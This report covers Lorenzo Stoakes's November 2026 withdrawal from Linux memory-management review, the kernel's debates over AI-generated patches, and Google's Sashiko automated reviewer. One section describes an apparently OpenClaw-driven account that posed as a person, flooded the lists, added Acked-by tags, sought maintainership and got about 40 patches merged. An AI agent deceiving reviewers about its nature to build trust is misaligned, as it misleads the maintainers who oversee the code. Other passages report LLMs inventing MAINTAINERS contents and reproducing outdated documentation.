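# Lorenzo Stoakes's withdrawal from Linux memory-management review over AI-generated patches

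## How changes to Linux memory management are reviewed

On 10 November 2026, Linux kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes sent out four patches removing himself as a reviewer of several parts of the kernel's memory-management code. In a message that TechPowerUp quoted in *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*, he explained that AI-generated patches now required more review time than he had, and that he would generally keep reviewing only in the areas he maintains.

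The kernel is the central program in a Linux system. It runs between the hardware and all other software, and divides the processor, memory, disks and network among the programs that use them. Most of the world's servers and every Android phone run it. Its developers, many of whom work for companies such as Google, Oracle and Arm, communicate mostly by email on public mailing lists. Anyone may propose a change by sending a patch, an email with the exact lines to add and remove. Developers send a larger change as a patch series, a numbered set of related patches.

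### What memory management does

Memory management (mm) allocates a computer's memory, tracks it and reclaims it. Each running program, or process, has what looks like a long private range of addresses. The kernel maps those addresses to pages of physical memory, usually of 4 kilobytes each, and this map changes constantly. In his conference talk *Where does my memory come from?*, Stoakes said the job includes tracking every mapping, duplicating a process when it forks, and merging and splitting address ranges.

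This report often refers to three parts of the memory-management code. Reclaim frees memory when the system runs short. Reverse mapping (rmap) records which processes use each page of physical memory. The kernel needs this information before it can move a page or take it away. The transparent huge pages (THP) code automatically uses large blocks of memory, typically 2 megabytes, so that the processor has fewer entries to look up and programs run faster.

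A mistake in any of this can harm programs that have no bugs of their own, since all programs get their memory from the same place. Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates* gave an example from August 2026, when a late test version of Linux 7.2 included a fix for a race condition in mm that led to a use-after-free. In a race condition, two processors run code in an order its author did not foresee. In a use-after-free, the kernel keeps reading or writing memory it has already given back, where something else may now be stored. The result can be a crash, silent data corruption or an opening for an attacker. Such a fault may appear only under rare timing, so a patch can pass all its author's tests and still be wrong. To catch the fault beforehand, a reviewer has to know which lock protects which record.

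### From an email to a Linux release

A thread from July 2026 shows how a patch reaches reviewers. On 2 July Lian Wang, a newcomer by Wang's own description, sent a series of five patches for DAMON, the kernel's tool for monitoring which memory programs use. The patches would have let DAMON collapse small pages into larger blocks and split them again. The subject line, preserved in a reply from DAMON's maintainer, Park (2026), in *[RESEND RFC PATCH v2 0/5] mm/damon*, contains several standard labels. "RFC" stands for "request for comments" and means the author wants opinions before asking anyone to merge the code. "v2" marks the second version of the series, "RESEND" means Wang was sending that version again, and "0/5" marks the covering letter that precedes the five patches.

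Before sending a patch, an author should find out who needs to see it. The kernel source lists these people in a text file, MAINTAINERS, which had more than 23,000 lines by early 2026. Each section covers one area of the kernel. F: lines give the area's files, M: and R: lines name its maintainers and reviewers, an L: line gives the mailing list, and a T: line gives the source tree where accepted changes collect. A script, get_maintainer.pl, finds the sections whose F: lines match the files a patch touches and prints the people and lists to copy.

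Wang's series added 272 lines across six files. Four of the files belonged to DAMON. The other two, which accounted for 55 of the new lines, or about a fifth, belonged to khugepaged, the part of the THP code that assembles huge pages in the background. Stoakes ran the script and pasted its output into his reply. The output named twelve people and three mailing lists. Park was included as the maintainer of DAMON. The script attributed the other eleven people to the THP section, with Andrew Morton, David Hildenbrand and Stoakes himself as maintainers and the other eight as reviewers.

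Wang had not sent the series to everyone who should have received it. Stoakes added the missing people to the thread and wrote that the series could not go in without the approval of the THP side. He said lightly that he was getting a little tired of pointing this out and ought to write a bot for it. The system does not stop emails from going to the wrong people, so someone has to notice the mistake. In this case it was Stoakes, one of the maintainers whose time the list is meant to save.

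The rest of the exchange was friendly. Wang replied that AI tools had helped with parts of the implementation and that Wang had reviewed and tested every line, but conceded that comments from Stoakes and Park had exposed major flaws in the architecture. Wang said the design would be rethought and offered to write the bot. Park answered that there was no hurry and that the mailing-list tool hkml already had the building blocks for such a check. Park said people had to run these by hand because Park lacked the computing resources to run a bot.

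Reviewers quote the patch in their email replies and write comments between its lines. The author answers or changes the code, then sends a new version to the same people. Each version of a five-patch series with a cover letter takes six emails, not counting the replies, which by custom also go to everyone.

People record their agreement to a patch in tags, single lines that they add by email and that stay with the patch permanently. The author adds Signed-off-by to certify the right to submit the code, and each person who later passes the patch on adds another. Acked-by means that someone with a stake in the area accepts the change, but has not necessarily read every line. Reviewed-by is stronger and means that someone has examined the patch and considers it ready to be merged. *MAINTAINERS: add mm reclaim section* (Stoakes, 2025), a change to the MAINTAINERS file, has Stoakes's sign-off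 first, then Acked-by lines from five other mm developers, a Cc line for a sixth, and finally Andrew Morton's sign-off. Even trivial changes get tags. In July 2026, Stoakes sent an Acked-by for a colleague's change of email address in *Re: [PATCH] MAINTAINERS: update address for Brendan Jackman* (2026).

Morton's sign-off means that he has taken the patch into his tree, the copy of the kernel source where he collects mm changes for testing. He has run mm for many years, but LWN.net, a news site for Linux developers, reported in *Leading items* (2026) that by May 2026 he was preparing to step down. The changes then go from his tree to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and publishes its releases. Torvalds accepts new work during the merge window, roughly two weeks at the start of each version, and then publishes a weekly release candidate (rc), which should contain mainly fixes. On 8 November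 2026, two days before Stoakes's withdrawal, Torvalds (2026) wrote in *Linux 7.4-rc2* that, apart from many scripted one- and two-line edits, that week's changes were roughly one third drivers, one third networking and related BPF code, and one third other changes, with mm among the main ones.

### Maintainers and reviewers

The difference between M: (maintainer) and R: (reviewer) matters here because Stoakes gave up R: lines in November and kept areas where he had an M: line. A maintainer is responsible for an area, and a change to it normally needs a maintainer's approval. Stoakes could tell Wang that the series would not go in without the THP side's consent because he was then one of THP's three maintainers. A reviewer receives copies of an area's patches and checks them, but is not responsible for the area. Maintainers may give a reviewer's objection great weight because they know who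 understands the code, but they make the decision.

People have moved between the reviewer and maintainer roles in both directions. In March 2026 Babka (2026), in *[PATCH] MAINTAINERS: add co-maintainer and reviewer for SLAB ALLOCATOR*, promoted Harry Yoo from reviewer to maintainer of the code that allocates small pieces of kernel memory, replacing Yoo's R: line with an M: line. Later that month Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH] MAINTAINERS: update MGLRU entry to reflect current status*, proposed making the maintainers of a newer reclaim method reviewers instead, because they had contributed little for over a year and had not reviewed much either. He said he meant nothing negative by it, and explained that mm now expected the maintainers of its parts to be active in both writing and reviewing code.

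M: and R: lines have the same effect on who gets mail, though. In Wang's case the script printed four maintainers and eight reviewers, and all twelve were to get every message. Developers have usually given notification as their reason for adding an R: line. Hildenbrand, in *[PATCH v1] MAINTAINERS: add MEMORY HOT(UN)PLUG section and add myself as reviewer*, listed himself in 2022 so that contributors could more easily work out whom to copy. A reviewer therefore gets as much of an area's mail as a maintainer does, but without a maintainer's say over what happens to the patches. Reviewers cannot control how fast patches arrive or block a bad series, and can only read it, ignore it, or ask the maintainers to act.

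No rule requires reviewers to respond to a patch. When a reviewer doesn't respond, the author waits and the maintainers must judge the patch with less help. Contributors expect reviews from the people listed in the MAINTAINERS file, so a reviewer who takes the job seriously but can no longer do it has a reason to remove their entry.

### How mm came to have named sections

For a long time the script gave little help to anyone changing mm. In 2019 the memory-management section did not list Morton. Liu (2019), in *MAINTAINERS: update information for "MEMORY MANAGEMENT"*, discovered this after searching the file for "Morton" and failing to find the mm tree. Morton good-humouredly agreed to be listed. He replied that the file would double in size if he listed everything he maintained, and he counted 364 identifiable trees that he looked after or once had.

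Stoakes began to change the arrangement in February 2024. Several recent patches had altered the memory-mapping code without its regular contributors hearing of them, so Stoakes (2024), in *MAINTAINERS: add memory mapping entry with reviewers*, gave that code its own entry and listed those contributors as reviewers. The larger effort came in the spring and summer of 2025. In April, Stoakes (2025), in *MAINTAINERS: add reverse mapping section*, gave reverse mapping its own section. He explained that he and Hildenbrand were suited to look after it because Hildenbrand had worked on it for years and Stoakes knew the part that deals with anonymous memory, which has no file behind it. *MAINTAINERS: add section for locking of mm's and VMAs* (2025) added a section for the locks that protect a process's memory map, under Suren Baghdasaryan, who had designed much of that locking.

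*[PATCH] MAINTAINERS: add core mm section* (Stoakes, 2025) added a section for the general code on 23 April. Stoakes wrote that he wanted to stop get_maintainer.pl from listing only Morton and the mailing list for mm files. Hildenbrand had volunteered to co-maintain the core code with Morton, and several reviewers joined them. A section for reclaim followed in May, with people from both the older and the newer reclaim methods. *MAINTAINERS: add mm memory policy section* (2025) covered memory policy and migration the same month, and *MAINTAINERS: add mm swap section* (2025) covered swapping to disk in June. Stoakes expected that after his July patch, *[PATCH] MAINTAINERS: rename MM to MM MISC, add missing files*, every mm file would have a section and named people. He kept a catch-all entry, called "misc", for anything in the mm directories that no other section covered, and copied the core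 section's maintainers and reviewers into it.

The THP section, which Stoakes proposed on 24 April 2025, drew the most discussion. Matthew Wilcox, another mm developer, worried that it would entrench huge pages as a separate concept, which he wanted to disappear because memory comes in various sizes. Stoakes replied in the thread, Stoakes (2025), in *[PATCH] MAINTAINERS: add mm THP section*, that he was taking no position on where the design should go. The files existed, the script had no information on who handled them, and he wanted them seen. Hildenbrand shared Wilcox's long-term aim and would not have minded putting the files under the core section already, but he thought a separate section was better for now to find the right reviewers. Zi Yan, one of those reviewers, argued that patches should go to different sets of experts, because otherwise one large group would receive all of them.

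The THP section also gives an idea of how much the reform increased the number of recipients. The script had once returned little beyond Morton's name for an mm file. Stoakes's first version of the section named two maintainers and six reviewers. Dev Jain asked to join the same day, bringing the total to nine, and Stoakes apologised for the omission and admitted that he had been guessing at names from the project's history. By the time of Wang's series in July 2026, the section listed eleven people, and Stoakes had moved up from reviewer to maintainer.

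The new sections spread out the mail less than Yan had hoped, because many of the same people are listed in several of them. Of the ten sections that listed Stoakes in March 2026, at least nine also listed Liam Howlett and at least seven listed Vlastimil Babka. Each patch now reached several people who understood it, as intended, but the experts with the broadest knowledge received almost everything. The sections did not cause all of that load, since many of the people in them were already doing the work, and anyone can subscribe to the linux-mm list and read every patch without being listed in MAINTAINERS. But the sections did let contributors request an expert's attention by running a script, which works well as long as the number of requests stays reasonable.

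### Stoakes and the roles he held

Goodtech's French report *Noyau Linux : un vétéran jette l'éponge* (2026) says Stoakes has contributed to the kernel since 2014 and dates his withdrawal to 10 November. He wrote *The Linux Memory Manager* (2026), a 1,300-page book that its publisher listed for that autumn and presents as the first definitive reference on the subject since 2004. For part of his career, he worked on memory management, but not as part of a job. He later announced on the kernel developers' social network, posting as ljs, that he was joining Oracle to work on it full-time, and told a colleague that he would finally have time for some patches he had been planning. He was still signing as an Oracle developer in late March 2026, but by the end of July he was signing from Arm, the chip designer.

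Before the summer of 2026, Stoakes was a maintainer in five entries of the MAINTAINERS file and a reviewer in five others. *MAINTAINERS, mailmap: update email address for Lorenzo Stoakes* (Stoakes, 2026) replaced his Oracle address in all ten entries that March.

| Section | Line | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse mapping | M: | Finds every process that uses a given page |
| Transparent huge pages | M: | Uses large blocks of memory automatically |
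| Memory mapping | M: | Keeps the map of each process's addresses |
| Memory mapping, locking | M: | Protects that map when several threads use it at once |
| Memory mapping, madvise | M: | Lets programs advise the kernel on how they will use memory |
| Core | R: | General mm code |
| Misc | R: | Everything in mm that has no other section |
| Reclaim | R: | Frees memory when the system runs short |
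| mm Rust | R: | Gives kernel code in the Rust language access to mm |
| Rust alloc | R: | Allocates memory for kernel code in Rust |

Core and misc, both on the reviewer side, are the least specialised of the ten entries, and misc has a catch-all that covers whatever the others miss. Their reviewers therefore see a wide range of patches from people they have never dealt with.

The table lists his roles as of March, and they may have changed by November. Syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), a log from an automated kernel-testing service, records a patch under review on 26 August that would delete his M: line for THP. Goodtech and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* both list KVM, the kernel's code for running virtual machines, among the duties he kept. This is probably a mistake, because none of the ten entries concerns KVM, and in September 2026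 his Mastodon profile, under the name Lorenzo, listed memory mapping and rmap as the areas he co-maintained.

He had also taken himself off a list before November. Stoakes (2024), in *[PATCH] MAINTAINERS: remove myself as vmalloc reviewer*, gave up reviewing vmalloc, the code that supplies the kernel with large areas of memory pieced together from scattered pages, on 2 June 2024. The patch only deletes one R: line. He wrote that he had not had the "bandwidth" for vmalloc patches lately and doubted that he could review them consistently in future. He did not explain why he lacked it. Morton committed the patch as *MAINTAINERS: remove Lorenzo as vmalloc reviewer* (2024), with copies to three other developers and no Acked-by. Leaving a reviewer's post is routine in the kernel, and he used the word "bandwidth" again when he did so in 2026.

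## First warnings and first generated patches, July 2025 to April 2026

Kernel developers were arguing about AI-generated patches before many such patches had reached memory management. In June 2025 Sasha Levin, who helps maintain the kernel's stable releases, described in a conference talk how he had used a large language model (LLM), an AI system that writes text and code, to generate a kernel patch. Jonathan Corbet, who edits LWN.net and maintains the kernel's documentation, reported in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (2025) that the news surprised some developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch. On 7 August Corbet wrote that memory management had not yet seen a flood of such patches.

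### Instructions for coding assistants

By then Levin had proposed instruction files for seven AI coding assistants, including Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, in *[PATCH 0/4] Add agent coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel* (Levin, 2025), a series of four patches dated 27 July. Such an assistant looks in a project's source for a file with a particular name and reads it before starting work. Levin's files all linked to one central document, so every assistant would get the same instructions. Assistants were to consult the kernel's guides to development and patch submission, keep lines to 80 characters, and identify themselves in each patch with a Co-developed-by tag. They were not to add a Signed-off-by line, which only a person can give.

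Stoakes objected the next morning, copying Torvalds into the thread, and predicted that the press would report the change as "Linux kernel welcomes AI patches", whatever Levin intended. He disliked that Levin had quietly asked for comments and then sent a version ready to merge only a weekend later. He wanted an official AI policy first, discussed at the Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of senior kernel developers. He also thought files for named commercial products might look like an endorsement.

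Vlastimil Babka, who wanted rules for developers to be set before rules for their software, called the series premature for a related reason. Corbet reported that Babka feared developers would think the configuration took care of everything and they needn't do more.

David Hildenbrand wrote that the change must not become a new way to overwhelm maintainers with AI slop, the developers' term for machine-generated submissions sent with little checking or understanding. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the senior maintainer of the stable releases, replied that such submissions were already arriving and that their number rose every week. Hildenbrand agreed that there were more of them, but said that in core memory management it was "not too bad for now". He considered QEMU, an emulator project that had essentially banned LLM-generated contributions, a good model, though perhaps too strict. He also expected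 that some contributors would be unable to explain their own code and would pass his questions to the tool that wrote it.

Levin replied that the kernel already accepted generated patches on the same terms as any others, and that most LLMs ignored the kernel's instructions. He said he was trying only to make LLMs follow the existing policies, not writing a new one. The project could later drop the file for any assistant that did poor work or attracted abuse. He had limited trust in LLMs himself and said he would use them only for mechanical changes and writing tests. Stoakes had just told him about asking one to read the MAINTAINERS file. The output had the wrong title for a section and made-up contents for it, and included an instruction to check if Stoakes did not believe it.

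Levin was worried about careful developers whose AI assistants did not know the kernel's conventions, and his files might have improved their patches. The files could do little about the people his critics were worried about, who did not understand the patches they submitted, because good formatting does not help an author answer a reviewer's questions. The files might even have made those patches harder to spot, since clumsy formatting is one sign of a careless submission.

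Few of the developers in the debate thought a ban would work. Kees Cook, who works on kernel security, called one unrealistic and unenforceable, and Mark Brown expected people to use AI tools regardless of the rules and not say so. On 28 July, Stoakes wrote that he wanted a compromise in which maintainers would have to opt in before their areas accepted AI-generated patches. Two days later, in an exchange that Levin quoted, he repeated that a written policy was not optional. Steven Rostedt was already drafting a policy.

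### What the Maintainers Summit concluded

The summit took place in Tokyo on 10 December 2025. According to LWN's account in the 18 December edition of *Leading items*, Levin opened with the points on which he saw agreement. He said that people remain accountable for their patches whether or not they used an LLM, and that patches a machine produces with no human involvement are unwelcome. He also said that maintainers decide for themselves whether to take generated work, and that contributors should disclose their tools in some way.

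The group did not make disclosure compulsory. Torvalds thought the group was overthinking the matter and should experiment, and Ted Ts'o noted that some people would lie. Levin was more hopeful, saying that the tools would follow a disclosure rule if the documentation contained one. He said he would write a patch asking the tools to add an Assisted-by tag, but would not try to enforce it.

Torvalds also told the meeting that problems with LLM-written code were purely hypothetical, because LLMs had not yet written much code for the kernel. About four of those present said they used LLMs for coding. Attendees were more enthusiastic about machine review. Alexei Starovoitov reported that automated reviews inside Meta were good about 60% of the time and made some good points another 20% of the time. Jens Axboe had given three people a five-line patch with a known bug, a reversed condition. None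 of them found it, but the automated tool did. Torvalds hoped that such tools would ease the long-standing shortage of reviewers, and said the project would need the tools once LLMs began submitting large amounts of kernel code.

Levin sent his documentation patch on 23 December, and Corbet merged it. It added a guide for coding assistants, with a pointer in the kernel's README file, in place of the separate files for each product. Stoakes had asked for a discussion first and instructions for the tools afterwards, and events roughly followed that order. The press coverage he had feared also came. When the guide shipped with Linux 7.0, one news site ran the headline *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026).

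### The January dispute

The policy for human contributors was a separate document. Dave Hansen posted its third draft on 6 January 2026 on behalf of the Technical Advisory Board, a committee of kernel developers. Contributors were to say which tools they had used, on which parts, and how they had tested the result. In his covering note, Hansen described this as existing practice, with no fundamentally new rules.

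Stoakes thought this missed the main problem. In *Re: [PATCH] [v3] Documentation: Provide guidelines for tool-generated content* (Stoakes, 2026), he argued that LLMs were "something entirely new". People using earlier tools still needed some knowledge of the kernel to produce a substantial patch, but someone with almost none can use an LLM to produce and send a complete series. The supply of patches can therefore grow very fast while the number of reviewers and their available hours stay about the same. He wanted the document to state plainly that maintainers could dismiss slop without further discussion.

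Hansen's draft already listed rejecting a contribution outright among a maintainer's options. Stoakes replied that the kernel did not work that way in practice. He said some maintainers might do it, but the community did not accept rejection without a justification.

Torvalds replied bluntly that evening that there was "*zero* point in talking about AI slop" because the people who send it would not label it. He said documentation was for people acting in good faith. He did not want it to side with either those who predict disaster or those who expect a revolution in software engineering, so he wanted it to treat LLMs as "just a tool".

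The next morning Stoakes said that he had never expected a document to solve the problem. He wanted to keep the press from reporting that the kernel now accepted AI patches, because he thought such coverage would bring more of them, and he wanted a text that he could cite when rejecting a series. He added that he was optimistic about AI in some areas, especially review, and praised the work of Chris Mason, who had written prompts for LLM reviewers.

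Dan Williams, another kernel developer, objected on different grounds, asking whether maintainers should be hunting for slop and what would happen when an accusation was false. He said maintainers could already tell a contributor that they did not trust the code, or did not trust the person to look after it, which would be more useful to the contributor than a bare accusation of slop. Stoakes agreed that nobody wanted a witch hunt and said he meant only very clear cases. But he did not think a maintainer could in practice dismiss a whole series that way. An LLM can write a series that adds an entirely new feature, and maintainers customarily give technical reasons for rejecting one. Working out those reasons takes the time they were trying to save.

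The dispute ended in a compromise on 12 January, when Hansen accepted a closing passage that Stoakes had proposed. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they cannot and submit it anyway, "maintainers are entitled to reject your series without detailed review". The passage covers all tools, as Torvalds wanted, and the document does not use the word "slop". Stoakes, posting on social media as ljs, called the wording emphatic enough for what he had wanted.

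### How the two arguments hold up

Torvalds was right that people sending AI slop would not label it. In March, when the Assisted-by tag had barely come into use, Corbet observed that people were clearly not using it. But Stoakes's request did not depend on labels. He wanted maintainers to have permission to reject slop, which they can use whenever the patch or the author's answers reveal it. Stoakes cited the new guidelines in April when he rejected a documentation patch.

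His claim that LLMs differ in kind from older tools is harder to settle. In July, Ts'o had said that any tool can multiply good or bad work. Rostedt quoted Ts'o's examples, which included people who search the source for a function with a bad reputation and send replacements that do not compile. In January, Michael Tsirkin wrote that LLM slop was "no different" from the stream of patches that silence warnings from checkpatch, the kernel's style checker. Stoakes replied to that message.

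These are fair precedents for careless mass submission, but weaker ones for the effort of reviewing generated patches. Checkpatch makes a narrow range of changes, so a reviewer who has seen one bad checkpatch patch can recognise the next at a glance. A generated series may propose a new feature, with a plausible explanation and tidy code, and the reviewer may have to trace the locking before discovering that the feature cannot work. Stoakes's argument is strongest for such patches.

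The other half of Stoakes's argument, that reviewing time stays fixed, was a simplification. Automated review might save some of that time, as Torvalds had said in Tokyo, and Stoakes partly agreed. No one in the January thread counted how many generated patches mm was receiving. Hansen thought the existing rules were working, and Stoakes answered that slop was increasingly an issue.

Dirk Hohndel, a former kernel contributor, suggested that Torvalds and Stoakes saw things so differently because Torvalds takes finished work from trusted maintainers and may never see how much garbage they receive. Stoakes quoted Hohndel's message with approval. Both men could therefore be accurately describing what they received, since little LLM-written code may have reached Torvalds in December, while a growing number of bad submissions reached only the maintainers below him.

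### The first cases in mm

Corbet described one such submission on social media in March 2026. Just over a week earlier, a newcomer had sent what Corbet called "a whole pile of machine-generated patches" to fill gaps in the memory-management documentation. Reviewers asked sharp questions and got no reply.

The contributor's silence bothered Corbet more than the text did. In the past, someone who had written many pages about memory management by hand would have cared enough to defend them. Kernel review partly tests whether new contributors are serious, because those who answer criticism and send a better version are more likely to be around later to fix the code. Someone who put little effort into a patch loses little by abandoning it, but the reviewers have already spent time on it. Corbet also doubted that such a person could maintain the work, since they had not written it and probably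 did not understand it.

Corbet had seen many recent patches without the Assisted-by tag. Many senders seemed not to know the rule, and he remarked that LLMs apparently did not read the documentation either. His remark about LLMs counts against what Levin had told the summit. One person replied that coding assistants do reliably read files with certain names, and suggested linking one of those files to the new guide. This suggestion resembled a part of Levin's July proposal that had been dropped, and it might have helped with careless but honest contributors. Developers had not settled whether to require disclosure, and they returned to the question later in the year.

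In the second case, in late March, Stoakes identified an account with a human name as a bot running on OpenClaw, a program that lets an LLM act through a person's email and other software with little supervision. By his count, the account had more than doubled its output within a week or two, to over 370 emails. Besides patches, Corbet said, the account had sent Acked-by replies to documentation patches that fixed typos, and had sought to become maintainer of the kernel's shared library code. It had then proposed a memory-tiering module for DAMON, the memory-monitoring tool. Tiering decides which data belongs in faster or slower memory, so this was a much larger proposal than a typo fix.

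About 40 of the account's patches were already in the kernel. Another developer asked whether to revert them all, because nobody could now trust the sender's Signed-off-by lines. Stoakes would not have minded, but said the patches were all trivial except the latest series, which the mm developers had rejected. The episode had done little damage to the code. But it showed that small generated patches could pass review while reviewers were mistaken about who was writing them, and a run of accepted patches is one way a stranger earns trust.

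It is less certain how far the account ran on its own. The account admitted that some of its work came from AI. Stoakes had an LLM assess the messages and concluded that all of the work was AI-generated, "most likely using openclaw", but he also wrote that a person behind the account was probably enjoying the fuss. An LLM's opinion about who wrote a text is weak evidence, though Stoakes also relied on the account's behaviour and considered the evidence overwhelming. He wanted a high bar for accusations in general, because he thought suspicion could turn into paranoia.

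In the same conversations, Stoakes favoured using AI to review patches, find and analyse bugs, and even detect slop. Writing as ljs in March, he called it a potentially huge "force multiplier" if an expert checked its output, people allowed for its limits, and everyone was honest. He saw little value in AI-written kernel code, which he was still calling useless in April. Sashiko, the automated reviewer that came into use on the kernel lists that spring, was the kind of tool he favoured.

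### The slab documentation patch

The April case is the easiest to check because the errors were matters of record. On 18 April 2026 a contributor proposed adding 26 lines to the documentation of the slab allocator, which hands out small pieces of memory to the rest of the kernel. The description of *[PATCH] docs: Add overview and SLUB allocator sections to slab documentation* (2026) listed SLAB, SLUB and SLOB as the allocator's three main versions. The proposed text called SLUB the default "on most modern systems".

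The kernel once had all three allocators, and whoever built a kernel chose among them. But Babka had written the patches that removed SLOB and then SLAB in 2023, which left SLUB as the only allocator rather than the default. Matthew Wilcox replied by quoting both patches and asking, "Care to revise?" Anyone who believed the new text might look for a setting that no longer exists, or for mm/slab.c, which the text named and Babka had deleted. In June, Wilcox and Babka agreed that new documentation should stop using the name SLUB, because there was no other allocator to distinguish it from.

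The contributor thanked Wilcox for the correction, then offered to remove the line about three allocators and admitted they might not have fully understood his point. That line was in the patch's description, so removing it would not have corrected the documentation. Harry Yoo asked the contributor to disclose any use of AI. Stoakes rejected the patch before the contributor answered, calling it "obvious, disrespectful, AI slop garbage" and linking to the guidelines he had helped write. In March, ten MAINTAINERS entries listed Stoakes, but none was for the slab allocator.

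Wilcox called the patch "a new low". He said the web had always carried outdated pages about the kernel, which its developers could do little about, but now LLMs had learned from those pages and people were using their output to replace correct information in the kernel's own documentation. Merging such a patch would make the old mistake official, and later models might learn it from there. Wilcox caught the error within hours, which suggests that review was working, at least for errors this obvious to an expert.

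The patch was only 26 lines, but it took up a lot of reviewers' time. Wilcox, Yoo, Stoakes and Babka all replied within twelve hours, and Hildenbrand joined them the next day. Some of that was their choice, since one short rejection would have been enough. Stoakes said he was harsh on purpose, to set a precedent so that anyone who sent such work, in good faith or not, would expect a very negative response. This approach risks treating a sincere beginner like a bot, and the contributor's replies that day seemed more confused than mischievous.

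Around the same time, Stoakes complained on social media, as ljs, that maintainers already had very little time. He said this was especially true of him now that his work on the public kernel was "moving towards hobbyist". So his reviewing time was shrinking that spring for a reason unrelated to AI.

### Hildenbrand's documentation rule

To avoid repeating the same argument, Hildenbrand drafted a short warning on 19 April for the front page of the mm documentation. He wrote that anyone who was not "a renowned expert" should talk to the experts before writing large parts of the documentation, and that "LLM generated slop from non-experts" would be rejected without further comment. He described such patches as the evolution of typo fixes, which take up review time and bring no benefit. He saw LLMs as only a small part of a larger problem. He expected more and more inexperienced people to develop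 by review, leaving the reviewers to find out what was wrong, and he was willing to teach only those likely to stay and help.

The next day, Hildenbrand (2026), in *[PATCH] docs/mm: clarify that we are not looking for LLM generated content*, sent a milder version that dropped both "slop" and the demand for renowned experts. He first admits that parts of the guide are incomplete, welcomes contributions, and asks newcomers to contact the relevant maintainers early. He then says that LLM-generated documentation from people unfamiliar with the details "shifts the real work onto reviewers", and that mm will reject it "without further comment". Experts may draft with an LLM if they check the result.

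Yoo approved the patch about three hours after Hildenbrand sent it, and Michal Hocko followed on 23 April. It received seven Acked-by tags in all and a Reviewed-by from Stoakes. In January Torvalds had dismissed the idea of writing about slop in the kernel's documentation, but now nine mm developers, counting Hildenbrand, had backed a rule against one form of it. The rule did not rely on slop senders to label anything, gave newcomers fair warning, and let a reviewer stop after one sentence.

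It is unclear whether the note was ever added to the kernel's documentation. It would have covered only documentation, where an expert can often spot a mistake by reading. Generated code still came under the January guidelines, which give the right of refusal to maintainers, not reviewers.

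## Automated review with Sashiko, from March 2026

Google made the main technical attempt to relieve kernel reviewers. On 17 March 2026, Roman Gushchin, a kernel developer there, announced an LLM-based patch reviewer in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026). Google's AI and infrastructure team built it, and Gushchin and a colleague wrote about it again in November in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026). Google pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the open-source code. Sashiko is the Japanese name for a kind of stitching that reinforces worn cloth.

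### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Sashiko monitors the general Linux kernel mailing list and several others, including linux-mm. When someone posts a series of patches, Sashiko tries to apply them to its own copy of the kernel source. SeongJae Park, DAMON's maintainer, said that when a review fails, it is usually because the patches do not apply.

The LLM then receives written instructions, or prompts. Some are general, and others are guides that each give the facts and rules that one part of the kernel's code relies on. Sashiko's prompts began with Chris Mason's collection, which had six guides to memory management by April. The LLM can also open other files to see how the surrounding code behaves.

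Sashiko reviews the patch in several stages, looking for different kinds of problem. On the *About Sashiko* page, its developers compare it to a team of specialists in areas including architecture, security, resource handling and concurrency. Gushchin said that working in stages had improved the discovery rate by almost 10%.

The stages are also meant to reduce false alarms, but an LLM carries out all of them. Fuad Tabba, a Google developer, maintains two of the guides. In *Citation Needed* (Tabba, 2026), his proposal for a conference session that October, he wrote that there was still no mechanical way to check whether a model with a correct guide reaches the right verdict. A person has to decide whether each finding is true.

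According to Gushchin, Sashiko uses an average of 3.5 million tokens per patch. Tokens are the word fragments that an LLM reads and writes. He recalled getting at most about a hundred tokens per second when he tried running Sashiko on his own laptop. At that speed, reviewing an average patch would take almost ten hours, so the free public service depends on Google's donation.

At first Sashiko published its reviews only on a website, though developers were already connecting it to b4 and hkml, two tools for handling kernel mail. Within two months it was also sending reviews by email. Each subsystem's maintainers choose whether Sashiko emails its reviews, and whether these go only to the patch author or also to maintainers, volunteers or the whole mailing list.

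The service launched with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and was still using it in mid-May. In July the project's documentation still gave results for that model. It is unclear which model Sashiko was using by December. An October Hackaday article is titled *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026), but "Meta AI" may refer to a separate system, since Meta already had its own automated reviews in 2025.

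### What the 53% figure measures

Gushchin tested Sashiko on bugs that people had already found and fixed. A kernel developer who fixes a bug normally adds a "Fixes:" tag naming the change that introduced it. Gushchin took 1,000 recent issues with such tags, without filtering them, and Sashiko found 53% of the bugs. The service's page gives 53.6%, also for 1,000 commits and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the documentation had the same figure in July.

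Human reviewers had missed every one of these bugs, so the test shows that Sashiko can find many bugs that people miss, which is a good reason to use it alongside human reviewers. But the sample leaves out bugs that reviewers catch before the code is merged, because those never get a Fixes: tag. The test therefore cannot support the claim in the project's documentation that Sashiko is above the human level "in some sense". Gushchin did not expect Sashiko ever to reach 100%, because some build failures and performance problems are nearly impossible to spot by reading code.

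The figure is also the developer's own measurement. It rose from the low 30s to the low 50s in a couple of months as the team changed the models, the stages and the prompts. If the team tuned and tested Sashiko on the same bugs, it may do somewhat worse on new patches.

Gushchin gave no false-positive rate. He would need patches known to be correct to measure one, and he asked for "a decent vetted set of officially perfect commits". Stoakes doubted that the kernel had any perfect commits, and said that his own certainly weren't. Gushchin's impression from reading Sashiko's reviews was that it was rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes nitpicked or raised too many minor issues.

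### Stoakes tries it on his own patches

Stoakes replied the day after the announcement. He thanked Gushchin and said he would fix some bugs that Sashiko had found in one of his own patch series. He added that it had also got quite a bit wrong and was much noisier than Mason's prompts running on Claude, Anthropic's LLM. He was already checking the website, but said that as a maintainer his answer on emailed reviews for mm was "not quite yet", though probably soon.

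Later that day Stoakes estimated that about half the comments on his series had been noise. The change log for the series' third version listed the problems that Sashiko had correctly raised. He wanted an easy way to mark which comments were right, because his constant workload made anything laborious difficult. In his experience, LLMs did worse on more creative tasks and better on tasks he could constrain more tightly.

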